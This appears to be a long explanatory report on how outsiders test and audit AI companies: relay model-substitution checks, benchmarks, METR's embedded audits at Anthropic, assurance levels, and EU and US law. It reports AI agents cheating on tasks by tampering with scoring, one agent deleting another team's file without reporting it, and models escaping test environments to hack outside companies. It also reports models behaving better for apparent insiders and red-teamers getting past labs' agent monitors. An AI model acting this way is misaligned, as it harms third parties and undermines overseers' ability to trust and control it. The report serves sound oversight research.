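Nobody outside OpenAI or Anthropic has the weights of GPT-6 Astra or Claude Opus 5, so Wu and colleagues compared relays with the official services. For each model, they chose 25 questions that it usually answered correctly but cheaper models often got wrong, and asked each question five times. They flagged 7 of 10 low-priced relays and 2 of 10 that charged the official price or more. With so few relays, the difference between the price groups could be due to chance (*p* = 0.07).

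One relay's "Claude Opus 5" answered 41% of the questions correctly, while the official service answered all of them correctly. The relay may have swapped the model, but the gap could also have another cause, such as added instructions that make the model refuse. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) describes a service that charged the official price for GPT-5 but gave answers that matched those of GLM-4-9B, a small open model.

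When Wu and colleagues repeated the comparison 11 to 18 days later, 7 of 35 relay-model pairs had gained or lost a flag. One relay that had matched the official service in the first round now sometimes answered that the 2025 Nobel Prize in Literature had not yet been awarded, possibly because part of its traffic was going to an older model. But the researchers did not compare the official service with itself on the same schedule, so they cannot say how many of the seven changes were due to chance.

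A relay may pass the test even if it sometimes substitutes a cheaper model. In a simulation that replaced a quarter of GPT-6 Astra's answers with answers from the cheaper GPT-6 Luna, the test raised a flag only 4% of the time.

Customers can check the bill more easily. For one question, the official service counted 36 input tokens, while three relays reported about 4,400. At one relay, the account balance showed that customers paid for the extra tokens. Those tokens may have come from hidden instructions or false accounting, and the tester cannot tell which.

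Identifying a model is easier when the provider cooperates. In *Auditor-Assisted Summary-Channel Verification for Hosted LLM Identity Substitution*, Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2026) propose that an auditor train each model to favour a secret list of words in the reasoning summaries that some services show their users. The auditor can later recognise the model from a summary alone. This certifies only the summary, so the provider could still have another model write the answer.

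### Tests of behaviour

A service that runs the advertised model can still behave badly. In December 2026, the AI safety company Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which publishes the results of 17 sets of tests. One set measures how often AI agents cheat on ordinary tasks. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that it has 25 scenarios in 11 simulated environments and that each variant runs five times. Cheating includes tampering with the scoring and crossing a boundary to reach the goal. One agent, asked to free up space in shared storage, deleted a large file that another team was still using and did not report it.

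GPT-6.2 Astra cheated least, at 0.8%, while Google's Gemini 4 Neon reached 8.0% and its Gemini 3.8 Flash 62.8%. These figures are averages over the scenarios, so a low figure can hide frequent cheating in one of them. An agent that cheated in 20% of runs in a single scenario and never in the other 24 would also average 0.8%, but the 20% would matter more to someone who planned to use it for that kind of task.

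Gray Swan keeps its test items private so that they stay out of training data. This makes the scores harder to inflate, but it also means outsiders cannot check whether they would call the same behaviour cheating. Such judgements might affect the order of models with similar scores, but are unlikely to account for the large gap between Google's two models.

A tester also has to choose which version of a service to test. Suppose a nonprofit sends a chatbot questions about how to vote, and uses the interface for software developers because it is easier to automate. If the company's public website has safeguards that the developer interface lacks, the error rate might not apply to voters who use the website. The nonprofit could check by repeating some of the questions there. Errors on the developer interface would still matter, since other companies may build products on it.

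### One correct answer and sixteen

Most published scores count how often a model is right on a single try. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models answer correctly every time. It has 136 groups of four similar questions, such as how many coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. Each model answered every question six times. The researchers used these answers to calculate the chance that a model would get a whole group right in four attempts at each question, which requires 16 correct answers.

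| Model | A single answer is correct | All 16 answers are correct |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 92.4% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 96.8% | 85.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 73.7% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2% | 63.0% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 68.7% | 18.6% |

If Astra's errors were independent, it would get all 16 right only about 70% of the time (0.978¹⁶). It did much better because it made most of its errors on a few questions that it got wrong every time. A tester would therefore learn very little by asking Astra the same question again, and would learn more by asking new ones. Flash-Lite was less predictable. In four attempts at a question, it was right at least once 84% of the time but all four times only 53% of the time, so a tester who asked once could easily get the wrong impression.

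The researchers kept only questions that at least one model had failed during development, and 73% of the wrong answers came from misreading an image, so these are not error rates for ordinary use. Opus 5.5 lost about four points in the last column because refusals also counted as failures. Individual volunteers answered 91% of the original questions correctly, but Kelly and colleagues did not measure whether people stay right over 16 attempts. The researchers work for Google, so this was not an independent test of the Gemini models.

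### Finding a fault and ruling one out

Outside testing is most reliable when it finds a fault. One wrong answer about a voting deadline proves that the chatbot can give it, and others can confirm the error without the company's help if the tester has kept the question, the settings and the reply. Comparisons between services are also fairly reliable when every service gets the same questions and the differences in results are large.

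The error rate that users experience is harder to estimate, because the tester needs a sample of the questions they really ask. Companies have these questions in their logs, but outsiders usually have to guess them. If a tester gets 3,000 error-free answers to invented questions, the upper limit on the error rate calculated from them may be far too low for the questions customers send.

Even a perfectly representative sample can miss a rare fault. If a service with a million requests a day fails on one in 100,000, it will fail about ten times a day. A set of 300 tests has a 0.3% chance of including such a failure, and a tester would need about 300,000 tests for a 95% chance of seeing one.

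More tests do not help if the fault depends on something the tester never tries. A lender's model might penalise applicants from a single village, and it would pass any number of tests that left that village out. An investigator with the lender's decision logs could compare refusal rates for every village without guessing which one mattered.

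## Inspections inside AI companies

An evaluator working inside an AI company can read its logs, open its training records and question its staff. Since 2025, a few developers of the most capable ("frontier") models have let independent evaluators do some of this. The evaluators have found security holes, weak evidence and a public statement in which a company left out its own doubts. But the companies decide how much the evaluators see, and in the most important case so far, the company removed most of the key evidence before publication.

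### What an inspector can learn

An auditor who has a model's weights can look for hidden behaviour and dormant abilities. Training records may show that the developer trained the model on questions from a published test, so that a high score on that test means very little. Logs contain customers' real requests.

Staff can explain decisions that nobody wrote down, such as why a safety team approved a release early. Krywko's *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* quotes Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies. In his view, auditors mainly need access to people, and having a million documents is no more useful to them than having none.

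Companies also use unreleased models, which outsiders cannot test. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) gives an example from Anthropic (RSI is recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that improves AI). Someone looking only at the company's public models could argue that its rate of progress had not changed, apart from one jump. Adding the recent internal models raised the estimated speed-up from about 1.7 to 1.9 times.

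Inspectors can also attack safeguards that customers never encounter. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, lists two such exercises in 2026. In one, a METR employee spent three weeks trying to get past some of the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its own AI agents, and found several new vulnerabilities. In the other, one person from METR and one from the safety group Redwood Research spent three weeks on OpenAI's monitoring system and also found several.

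Testing a model from inside the company can distort the results, however. In August 2026 researchers at Transluce, a nonprofit AI lab, gave models the same tasks but varied who appeared to be asking. According to Krywko, when the user appeared to work for an AI company, the models tended to reason longer and more critically and to answer more cautiously. The effects were small on average, but an auditor with an employee's account could see slightly better behaviour than customers do. Auditors could avoid this by reading logs of customers' conversations, but Jacob Steinhardt, who leads Transluce, objects that sampling conversations does not help anyone anticipate new problems.

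### Four levels of assurance

Two audits can reach the same conclusion after very different amounts of checking. Brundage and colleagues propose grading audits on four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to show this difference.

| Level | What the auditor takes on trust | What the auditor examines | Status in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Much of what the company provides | Mainly one system, with some non-public information | The best current practice |
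| AAL-2 | Fewer of the company's statements | More non-public information, and risks across the company | A near-term goal for the leading developers |
| AAL-3 | Less again, since the auditor checks more claims directly | The full range of relevant systems, processes and risks | Not yet feasible |
| AAL-4 | Nothing that could hide a significant deception | The same range, in enough depth to rule out such a deception | Not yet feasible |

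The access they have in mind includes model internals, training processes, records of how the company divides its computing power, minutes of its decisions, and interviews. An auditor would get more of this access at each successive level.

They count METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) among the first AAL-1 audits. Anthropic had argued that two of its models, Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, posed a very low but not negligible risk of acting on their own in ways that contributed to a later catastrophe. METR read the unredacted draft and other internal material, sent the company written questions and interviewed staff. METR said afterwards that its methods would not have held up against a developer trying to game the review. An AAL-1 audit can therefore catch honest mistakes and poor reasoning, but a company trying to deceive its auditor would have a good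 chance of succeeding.

Brundage and colleagues consider the top two levels out of reach for technical and organisational reasons. To rule out deception, an auditor would have to know that the company had handed over all its logs, that the inspected weights were the ones in use, and that nobody was running an undeclared training job elsewhere. Cryptography could in principle verify some of this, but proofs of training are still far too slow, and interpretability tools cannot yet rule out hidden behaviour.

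Audits can also expose company secrets, because a company that shows an auditor everything has to trust every member of the audit team. Brundage and colleagues suggest letting only part of the team see the most sensitive material, on the company's premises, or having an AI system analyse it and pass on only a summary. The second option would require someone to audit that AI system too. Brundage and colleagues also want companies and governments to fund research and early trials of AAL-3 methods before anyone urgently needs them.

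### METR inside Anthropic

METR's access to Anthropic grew considerably during 2026. For its assessment of Claude Mythos 5.1, published on 1 September, METR (2026) relied mainly on information from Anthropic, which included scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with one staff member. METR also had ten working days to run a few of its own tests. METR drafted the summary, Anthropic could edit it, and METR approved the final text.

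In October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced "employee-like access" for a METR team. Six METR employees received company equipment, a workspace and access to internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools*. Anthropic compares them to the examiners whom regulators station inside large banks, though a bank, unlike Anthropic, cannot ask its examiners to leave.

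Anthropic cannot veto METR's reports, but it can require narrow redactions. Dario Amodei, its chief executive, said in September that the company would keep the right to remove proprietary, legally privileged or security-sensitive material, but could not remove a finding merely because it was unfavourable. Two other evaluators, SecureBio and Accenture, have less access and more limited rights to publish. Anthropic says evaluators need expertise and must be independent, holding no shares in the company and not depending on it for money or for their operations.

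### What METR found

In a February 2026 risk report, Anthropic argued that there was very little risk of Claude Opus 4.6 causing a catastrophe by automating research. METR (2026) reviewed the argument using non-public material and judged that the evidence did not support it. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey about how people used the model, which METR criticised for its small sample, framing and coarse questions. METR also noticed that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". Outsiders could have questioned the sample size, but they would probably not have spotted the missing answer without the underlying data. METR still agreed with Anthropic's conclusion, because its own tests and the model's record since release supported it.

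METR's next inspection of this subject was much larger. From 12 August to 29 October, the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at Anthropic and held about fifteen interviews, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They saw data on training, computing power, staff numbers and unreleased models, and the company's forecasts for a future model. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though they would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times as fast.

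The main public evidence of acceleration is an index that combines scores on many benchmarks. Since October 2025, Anthropic's models have risen on it 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. But the figure depends on the analysis. Other reasonable choices gave results from 1.1 to 2.9, so these numbers alone can't show whether the pace rose slightly or nearly tripled. Including other developers' models gave 1.4. METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or that its rivals tune their models more closely to benchmarks.

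METR also compared the public and private versions of Anthropic's August risk report. In the public version, Anthropic stated that AI was making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the central estimate in the private version was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but considered a true figure above two plausible. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of the private indicators, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

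The public sentence may have been literally true. METR guesses that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration it measured, which would put the speed-up from AI alone at about 1.7 (1 + 0.8 × 0.9). But readers of the public version could not tell how close the estimate was or how unsure the company was about it. This is the clearest example of what an inspection can add, because testing Anthropic's models could not have revealed a difference between two versions of a document.

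The difference mattered in practice because Anthropic's safety policy sets an early warning threshold for AI-accelerated research. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with the company that catastrophic risk from its models was low as of 15 July, but considers it plausible that the models had already crossed the threshold. METR published the review on 5 November. Five days later, Anthropic announced in an amended securities filing that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models and not on what it had observed. The timing suggests that METR's review played some part, but doesn't prove it.

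### The missing evidence

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) opens with a notice that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic's stated purpose was to keep its confidential information from speeding up rival developers. METR could still publish its main conclusions and had the right to disclose that there were redactions and whether its findings depended on the redacted evidence. It included a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

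Anthropic has a serious reason for withholding the evidence. A detailed account of how a company doubled its pace would help its competitors do the same, which many people who worry about AI would not want. But METR says that much of the missing evidence has several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organisations are unsure how to combine it. Readers can more easily do without evidence that any competent person would interpret the same way, but another expert might have reached a different conclusion from this evidence, and nobody outside the two organisations can find out.

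Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but was giving her own views, had argued for a higher standard a few weeks earlier in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026). She accepts that outsiders have to trust evaluators not to lie, but argues that they should not also have to trust evaluators' judgement on hard scientific questions. If evaluators publish their evidence and methods, other scientists can tell which evaluators are competent, and companies will find it harder to get away with choosing friendly ones. The November assessment falls well short of this standard. Cotra thought METR had come fairly close to it in its August report on an incident in which OpenAI's agents hacked systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

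One remedy for redaction is to show the full report to someone with a duty to the public. Brundage and colleagues suggest giving unredacted reports to boards and, in some cases, regulators. Mowshowitz accepts the redactions as a condition of having the assessment at all, but wants Congress to demand the complete text. Either arrangement would let someone Anthropic did not choose read METR's reasoning in full.

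### OpenAI's assessors and the White House accord

In mid-November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026) announced agreements with four organisations: METR; Transluce; Apollo Research, which studies deceptive behaviour in AI models; and Goodfire, an interpretability company. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently. OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask to delay publication. Having four assessors makes it less likely that they will all overlook the same thing, as long as their scopes overlap.

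The US government has meanwhile persuaded more companies to make similar promises. The White House released its accord on AI on 29 September and published deadlines on 3 December. Stan (2026) reports in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* that SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic have each agreed to hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026. By the same date, each company is to form an internal team to monitor model safety and announce a timetable for technical safety controls. By 31 January 2027, it must put minimum internal standards for those controls in place and aim to have an independent board committee meet to review compliance.

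The pledges are voluntary, and the companies have set no deadline for the auditors to finish, so a company could meet the December deadline by signing a contract. The order of the deadlines is also odd, because the auditors may arrive a month before the standards they are supposed to check the company against.

Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, points out that the accord does not define who may carry out an assessment, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two companies could keep the same promise with audits of very different quality. Desai's firm sells accredited AI assessments and would benefit from stricter rules about who may do the work, but the accord does leave this gap. A company could hire the consultants who designed its controls to check whether those controls worked.

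### Money, access and friendship

An auditor who depends on a client for income has a reason to be lenient. METR tries to avoid this by taking no payment from the companies it inspects. In August 2026 it reported raising about $71 million in commitments in six months. But METR does accept access and free use of models from AI companies, and it could not do this work without either. Since the arrangements are voluntary, a company that disliked a report could decline to invite METR back.

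The evidence so far on whether companies tolerate criticism from inspectors is mildly encouraging. METR called Anthropic's evidence inadequate in May and received much more access in the autumn. However, a company that volunteers for inspection is likely to tolerate criticism better than one that does not, so other companies may react less well.

Who pays auditors will matter more as auditing spreads, because few evaluators can raise $71 million from sources other than the companies they audit. Brundage and colleagues call for urgent work on alternatives to direct payment by the audited company. A levy on all frontier developers, with an independent body assigning the auditors, would most fully separate auditors' income from the companies they audit. They also propose that auditors disclose financial ties, that people wait before moving between a developer and its auditor, and that standard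 contract terms stop companies from shopping around for a lenient auditor. The field is so small that contributors to their own paper include employees of METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, all of which now have agreements with OpenAI.

Even an unpaid auditor can become too friendly with a company's staff. Chiodo predicts that embedded auditors will enjoy the staff drinks on Friday nights and find it hard to criticise people who have become almost their friends. Lilian Edwards, an emeritus professor of law at Newcastle University, calls the setup "an absolute recipe for cultural capture". METR's November reports were not especially friendly, but they appeared only three weeks after Anthropic announced the new arrangement, so they are weak evidence of how the same people would write after two years of working there. Rotating the auditors would help, but it would remove people who have learned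 how the company works.

The auditor's own security is also a concern, because deep access makes an auditor worth attacking. METR (2026) disclosed two incidents from that spring. In the first, attackers stole a key to public models and ran up a large bill. In the second, attackers probed METR's systems and tried to reach internal data through an access point that METR had exposed by mistake. METR believes the attackers obtained nothing sensitive, but considers both incidents near misses.

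### Too few auditors and too many models

METR's assessment of Anthropic took about 27 person-weeks and addressed one broad question. Brundage and colleagues want audits to cover four kinds of risk: deliberate misuse, unintended behaviour, poor information security, and social effects such as emotional dependence on chatbots. If auditing each kind took as much work as METR's assessment, one round of audits at all six companies in the accord would need about 12 person-years. That would take a modest number of people, but they would need rare skills, and most people with those skills can earn far more by building models. Chiodo's standard would require many more people, since he thinks an audit team needs someone to match every role in the development team.

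Brundage and colleagues propose accrediting auditors, letting small organisations combine their expertise, and automating routine checks. These measures would take time, and the companies have agreed to hire auditors by the end of December, so in the short run a few groups will probably inspect several companies each. An auditor who has seen two companies' safeguards can tell which are weaker, but a flaw in one group's methods could affect the results at every company it inspects.

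Models change faster than auditors can report on them. METR's verdict on the models Anthropic had on 15 July came out nearly four months later. By then METR had published short assessments of two newer models, Claude Mythos 5.1 and Claude Opus 5.5. For a reader who wanted to know whether Anthropic's current models were safe, the more thorough review was already out of date.

Embedded staff can see a new model before its release, which partly solves the problem of audits going out of date. Brundage and colleagues recommend inspecting things that change slowly, such as how a company makes safety decisions, at regular intervals, and automatically monitoring things that change daily. A major release or a serious incident would trigger an extra review. They also want each audit to list the assumptions it depends on, so that its conclusions lapse when any of them stops being true. This would be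 easy to adopt now, and it would stop a company from citing an old audit in support of a new model.

### Whom an audit protects

Desai describes an evaluator who accepts a narrow scope, tests competently and issues a favourable report, which customers then take as an endorsement of the whole system. METR makes the limits of its reviews clear, since each covers a named section of Anthropic's risk report. But if auditors only check what a company has chosen to claim, the company decides what they examine. Cotra thinks companies' claims about losing control of AI are mostly too vague to verify. She would rather have investigators form their own hypotheses about the risks and look for evidence.

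*Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right*, from the Center for Democracy and Technology, an American civil liberties group, warns that a badly designed audit system could neglect the harms that affect people most and protect companies more than the public. The case that supporters make for auditing gives some grounds for this concern. Brundage and colleagues say that an audit can help a developer in court, and can help a business that uses the model show that it took reasonable care. That is fair if the audit was thorough, but a narrow audit might also persuade a judge that a company took reasonable care.

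The inspections described here all concerned catastrophic risks or the control of AI agents, and none examined whether a model treats groups of people equally. Brundage and colleagues do not include discrimination in their four categories either, though it could sometimes count as unintended behaviour. Their scheme also excludes companies that only use models built by others, so it would not have covered the Finnish lender, even though the evidence against the lender was in the kind of internal records that their auditors would read. They argue that other audits should cover particular uses, and that those audits can be fully credible only if someone has also inspected the underlying model. This division of labour is reasonable, but inspections of frontier companies have so far attracted far more money and attention than audits of particular uses.

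### The example of financial auditing

Accountants have dealt with most of these problems for longer. Financial auditing shows that companies can survive giving outsiders access to their most sensitive records, but also that paid auditors can miss serious problems. The American energy company Enron collapsed in 2001 and the German payments company Wirecard in 2020, each after years of favourable audits. Brundage and colleagues attribute such failures to auditors' dependence on a few large clients for most of their revenue.

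After the Enron scandal, Congress created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), a nonprofit that inspects the auditors of companies listed on American stock exchanges and can fine or bar those auditors. The PCAOB gets most of its money from a levy on listed companies, and a federal agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission, approves its standards. Brundage and colleagues want a similar "auditor of auditors" for AI, with government-approved standards and the power to withdraw an auditor's accreditation.

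Such a body could start by enforcing rules on conflicts of interest and record-keeping, which do not depend on the state of AI research, although conflicts of interest have survived the reforms in accounting. It would struggle to judge whether an audit's methods were good enough. Accountants check a company's books against detailed rules about what counts as revenue or debt, but nobody has comparable rules for measuring the risk that an AI system will escape human control.

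Accountants use the term "expectations gap" for the public's belief that a clean audit rules out fraud, when auditors promise much less. People could easily misunderstand AI audits in the same way. For example, METR agreed that the models Anthropic had on one day in July posed a low risk of catastrophe from automated research, but people could easily repeat that as a finding that Anthropic's AI is safe.

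## Legal requirements and their record

METR can inspect Anthropic only as long as Anthropic agrees. A law can make inspection mandatory, and legislators in Europe and the United States have passed several that require AI companies to keep records, publish safety plans or submit to audits. Most of the strictest requirements have not taken effect yet. The audit law with the longest record, a New York City law on hiring tools, has produced very few published audits, probably because employers decide for themselves whether it covers them.

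### What the EU requires of high-risk systems

The EU's AI Act, passed in 2024, sorts AI systems by use. Its heaviest duties apply to "high-risk" uses, which include assessing creditworthiness and screening job applicants. The Finnish lender's score would probably count as high-risk. Articles 9 to 15 set out how the provider (the company that develops the system or sells it under its own name) must build and document a high-risk system.

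| Article | Duty | What someone still has to decide |
|---|---|---|
| 9. Risk management | Look for foreseeable risks throughout the system's life, reduce them, and test against metrics and thresholds set in advance | Which thresholds to use, and how much remaining risk is acceptable |
| 10. Data | Use relevant and sufficiently representative data, and look for and correct biases that could lead to illegal discrimination | Which groups to compare, and how large a gap matters |
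| 11. Documentation | Write technical documentation before the system goes on sale, and keep it up to date | How much detail is enough |
| 12. Logging | Build the system so that it records events automatically | Which events are relevant |
| 13. Transparency | Make outputs clear enough for the businesses that use the system to interpret, and give instructions that state its accuracy and limits | How well those businesses need to understand an output |
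| 14. Human oversight | Enable people to interpret outputs correctly, override them and stop the system | How to tell whether an interpretation is correct |
| 15. Accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity | Reach an "appropriate" level of each | What level is appropriate |

Most entries in the last column are parameters that someone has to choose. European standards bodies are supposed to set many of them but have not finished.

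Of the legal duties, logging would have helped most in the Finnish case, where an ombudsman needed more than a year to establish what had happened. Prighter's *Article 12* reproduces the three purposes that logs must serve: identifying situations where the system may present a risk or has changed substantially, helping the provider monitor it after sale, and helping the business using it monitor its operation. *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* argues that ordinary system logs are not enough when people and AI work together, because many failures come from confusion over roles or from poor supervision. For example, a log might show that a loan officer confirmed a refusal, but not whether she had opened the applicant's file first.

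Article 14 has a similar weakness. Seth and Sankarapu (2026) point out in *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands* that the article calls for overseers to interpret outputs correctly without specifying how faithful an explanation must be or how to check this. A provider could arguably comply by supplying saliency maps that fail a basic faithfulness test.

The duty to look for bias used to conflict with privacy law. A lender needs data on ethnic origin to compare refusal rates between ethnic groups, and EU law restricts the use of such data. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) reports that a July 2026 amendment widened the legal basis for using it to detect bias.

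Under the EU AI Act, providers assess their own compliance for most high-risk uses, including lending and hiring. Authorities can demand the documentation and logs later. The Act therefore requires systems to be auditable much more often than it requires an independent audit.

### Duties in force and duties postponed

Articles 9 to 15 were due to apply to the first group of high-risk systems from August 2026. A few days beforehand, the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them. The timetable is now as follows:

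| Date | What starts to apply |
|---|---|
| February 2025 | Bans on certain practices, such as social scoring |
| August 2025 | Duties for providers of general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots |
| 2 August 2026 | The Commission's power to enforce those duties, and most transparency duties, such as telling people that they are talking to a machine |
| 2 December 2026 | The duty to mark AI-generated content so that software can detect it |
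| 2 December 2027 | Articles 9 to 15 for uses such as hiring, credit, education and law enforcement |
| 2 August 2028 | Articles 9 to 15 for AI built into regulated products, such as medical devices |

*Digital Omnibus on AI*, a summary by the law firm Cobalt, attributes the delay to unfinished technical standards, conformity assessment systems and Commission guidelines. This is reasonable, since a company cannot aim for an "appropriate" level of accuracy if nobody has said what that means. But the delay also means that nobody can yet say how well these seven articles work. A lender that introduced a score like Svea Ekonomi's tomorrow would still be open to the discrimination charge that the Finnish tribunal upheld under older equality law, but it would not yet have to keep the logs that could prove the charge.

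### The Commission's powers over general-purpose models

The Act's rules on general-purpose models are further along. Providers of the most advanced models must assess and reduce "systemic" risks, meaning large-scale risks such as those to public safety. The European Commission supervises these providers through its AI Office, and since August it has been able to demand information, evaluate models, order a company to reduce a risk or withdraw a model, and impose fines. WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) gives the maximum fine as €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

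The power to evaluate is the most relevant to auditing. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* explains that the office can use it when the information a company supplies is insufficient, or when the Act's panel of scientists issues a formal alert about a systemic risk. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), adopted in July, sets out what evaluators may then access, including the model's weights, its source code and the infrastructure that hosts it. Evaluators may also alter the model's internal state while it runs. Their access may match or exceed that of the company's own employees. The Commission can also order the company to switch off any logging of the evaluators' activity, which would prevent the company from studying their tests to prepare for the next round.

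On paper, this goes well beyond what METR has at Anthropic, because the company cannot refuse. Finding independent evaluators may be harder. When the Commission appoints outside experts, it must consider any contracts they have had with any provider over at least the previous 12 months. METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire all have agreements with OpenAI. These agreements do not automatically disqualify them, but the Commission may often have to choose between the most experienced evaluators and the most independent.

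The Commission also intends to use these powers sparingly. Its document *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* calls technical discussions with companies the "first tool of choice" and reserves formal powers for cases where discussion is not enough. Limited staffing may be another reason for restraint. Before the powers took effect, Pisonero Hernández reported in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office* that fewer than a third of the office's staff worked on AI safety.

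### Investigating escapes from a test

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face. Anthropic disclosed that a Claude model had reached the internet during testing and attacked three outside organisations. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported in October that the EU was looking into both companies. According to *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026), they had already handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office found these insufficient and sent formal requests. Its questions to developers cover security (including whether models run in environments they cannot break out of), external evaluation, and how companies monitor the use of their models.

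*EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) cites a Bloomberg story that formal proceedings could open in December or be delayed until January. The Commission's spokesperson said only that it was assessing the companies' replies.

Some lawyers doubt that the Act applies to the two incidents, because both happened during testing and the Act exempts research, testing and development that take place before a company puts a model on the market. *EU AI Act Research Exemptions Under Scrutiny* notes that the exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions. However, the Act uses that phrase for planned trials outside the laboratory, so it poorly describes an accidental escape, even one that involved an attack on a real company's computers.

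The Commission has a better argument in Article 55, which requires providers of the most advanced models to address systemic risks that may stem from a model's development as well as its sale or use. That wording would make little sense if everything before release were exempt. People familiar with the case told Bloomberg that the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. The exemption would also be harder to invoke for any model already on sale at the time of the test.

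A ruling for the companies would exempt the unreleased models they use internally from the Act. The Commission could then demand a model's weights only after the model's release, but these accidents happened before release.

### Three American state laws

The United States has no comparable federal law, and three states have filled part of the gap. Most of the duties in California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, apply to developers that have annual revenue above $500 million and train models with a very large amount of computing power. These developers must publish a framework explaining how they manage catastrophic risks, publish a report with each new model, and tell the state about critical safety incidents within 15 days. They must disclose in the report how far outside evaluators were involved, but they do not have to involve any.

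New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, is similar but shortens the deadline for reporting incidents to 72 hours. Fines can reach $1 million for a first violation.

Illinois's SB 315 also takes effect at the start of 2027 and is the first state law to require independent audits of frontier developers. The audits are annual and begin in 2028. According to Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*, the law also regulates auditors' access, how long companies keep the results and what they must publish.

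SB 53's ban on materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk could matter more than its reporting duties. The ban exempts statements a company made reasonably and in good faith. The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation, and a company can also incur a penalty for breaking its own published framework. But a regulator can seldom tell from a public document alone that it is misleading. METR learned how much doubt Anthropic had left out of its August risk report only because it could read the private version. Nothing suggests that the omission broke California law, but the state would need the same kind of access to find a statement that did.

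### The audit gap

Seth and Sankarapu tried to measure how far laws and guidelines depend on checks that outsiders cannot perform. They examined 21 instruments from around the world, among them parts of the AI Act, SB 53, several voluntary codes and a California bill that the governor vetoed. For each one they worked through four questions:

1. What does the text require a developer to document, test or produce?
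2. What would have to be true of the model for the developer to meet that requirement?
3. What evidence does the instrument accept?
4. What access level does that evidence presume?

They then compared this with the access that outside evaluators such as METR routinely had under voluntary agreements in 2024 and 2025. They call the difference the audit gap.

| Rating | Meaning | Number of instruments |
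|---|---|---|
| Green and amber | Outsiders can routinely check some of the claims | 1 |
| Amber | Outsiders could check the claims in part, with better arrangements for access | 16 |
| Red | Checking needs access that outsiders do not have at scale | 3 |
| No rating | | 1 |

Singapore's AI Verify, a testing toolkit with a questionnaire, is the one instrument rated partly green. It did well because tests can settle most of its claims, such as a claim that a bias metric stays within a documented limit. The instruments rated red are SB 53, the AI Act's rules on human oversight and conformity assessment, and the vetoed bill.

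Seth and Sankarapu base these ratings mainly on a sound argument: tests of behaviour cannot show that a model has no hidden goal. But the ratings also depend heavily on judgement. They record the same presumed access (test results and documentation) for SB 53 and Article 55 of the AI Act, yet rate SB 53 red and Article 55 amber. The ratings differ because they read SB 53 as requiring developers to show that a model has no hidden goals. The law requires developers to describe how they assessed catastrophic risk, which they can do honestly while admitting that they are unsure.

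They acknowledge that they checked only four of the 21 instruments against the original legal text and relied on summaries for the others. SB 53 was one of the four, yet they wrongly say it has no civil penalties. They also concede that regulators may have accepted the gap deliberately. Regulators in other fields often require a company to follow a careful process, because nobody could prove the outcome they want.

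Their coding also predates the Commission's July regulation, which gives evaluators a legal way to access a model's weights. The regulation narrows the gap in access but does not address the lack of tools.

Seth and Sankarapu concede that testing a model's behaviour is often enough to check for demographic bias, specified kinds of robustness and narrow limits on what the model can do. An auditor can find out whether a hiring tool scores women lower than men from the scores and the applicants' sex, without seeing the model's weights. If lack of access and immature tools were the main obstacles to enforcement, a law that required only this kind of audit should work well.

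### New York City's law on hiring tools

New York City's Local Law 144, enforced since July 2023, bars employers from using an automated tool to screen candidates for jobs or promotions unless an independent auditor has tested it for bias within the past year. Employers must also publish a summary of the audit and notify candidates that the tool is in use.

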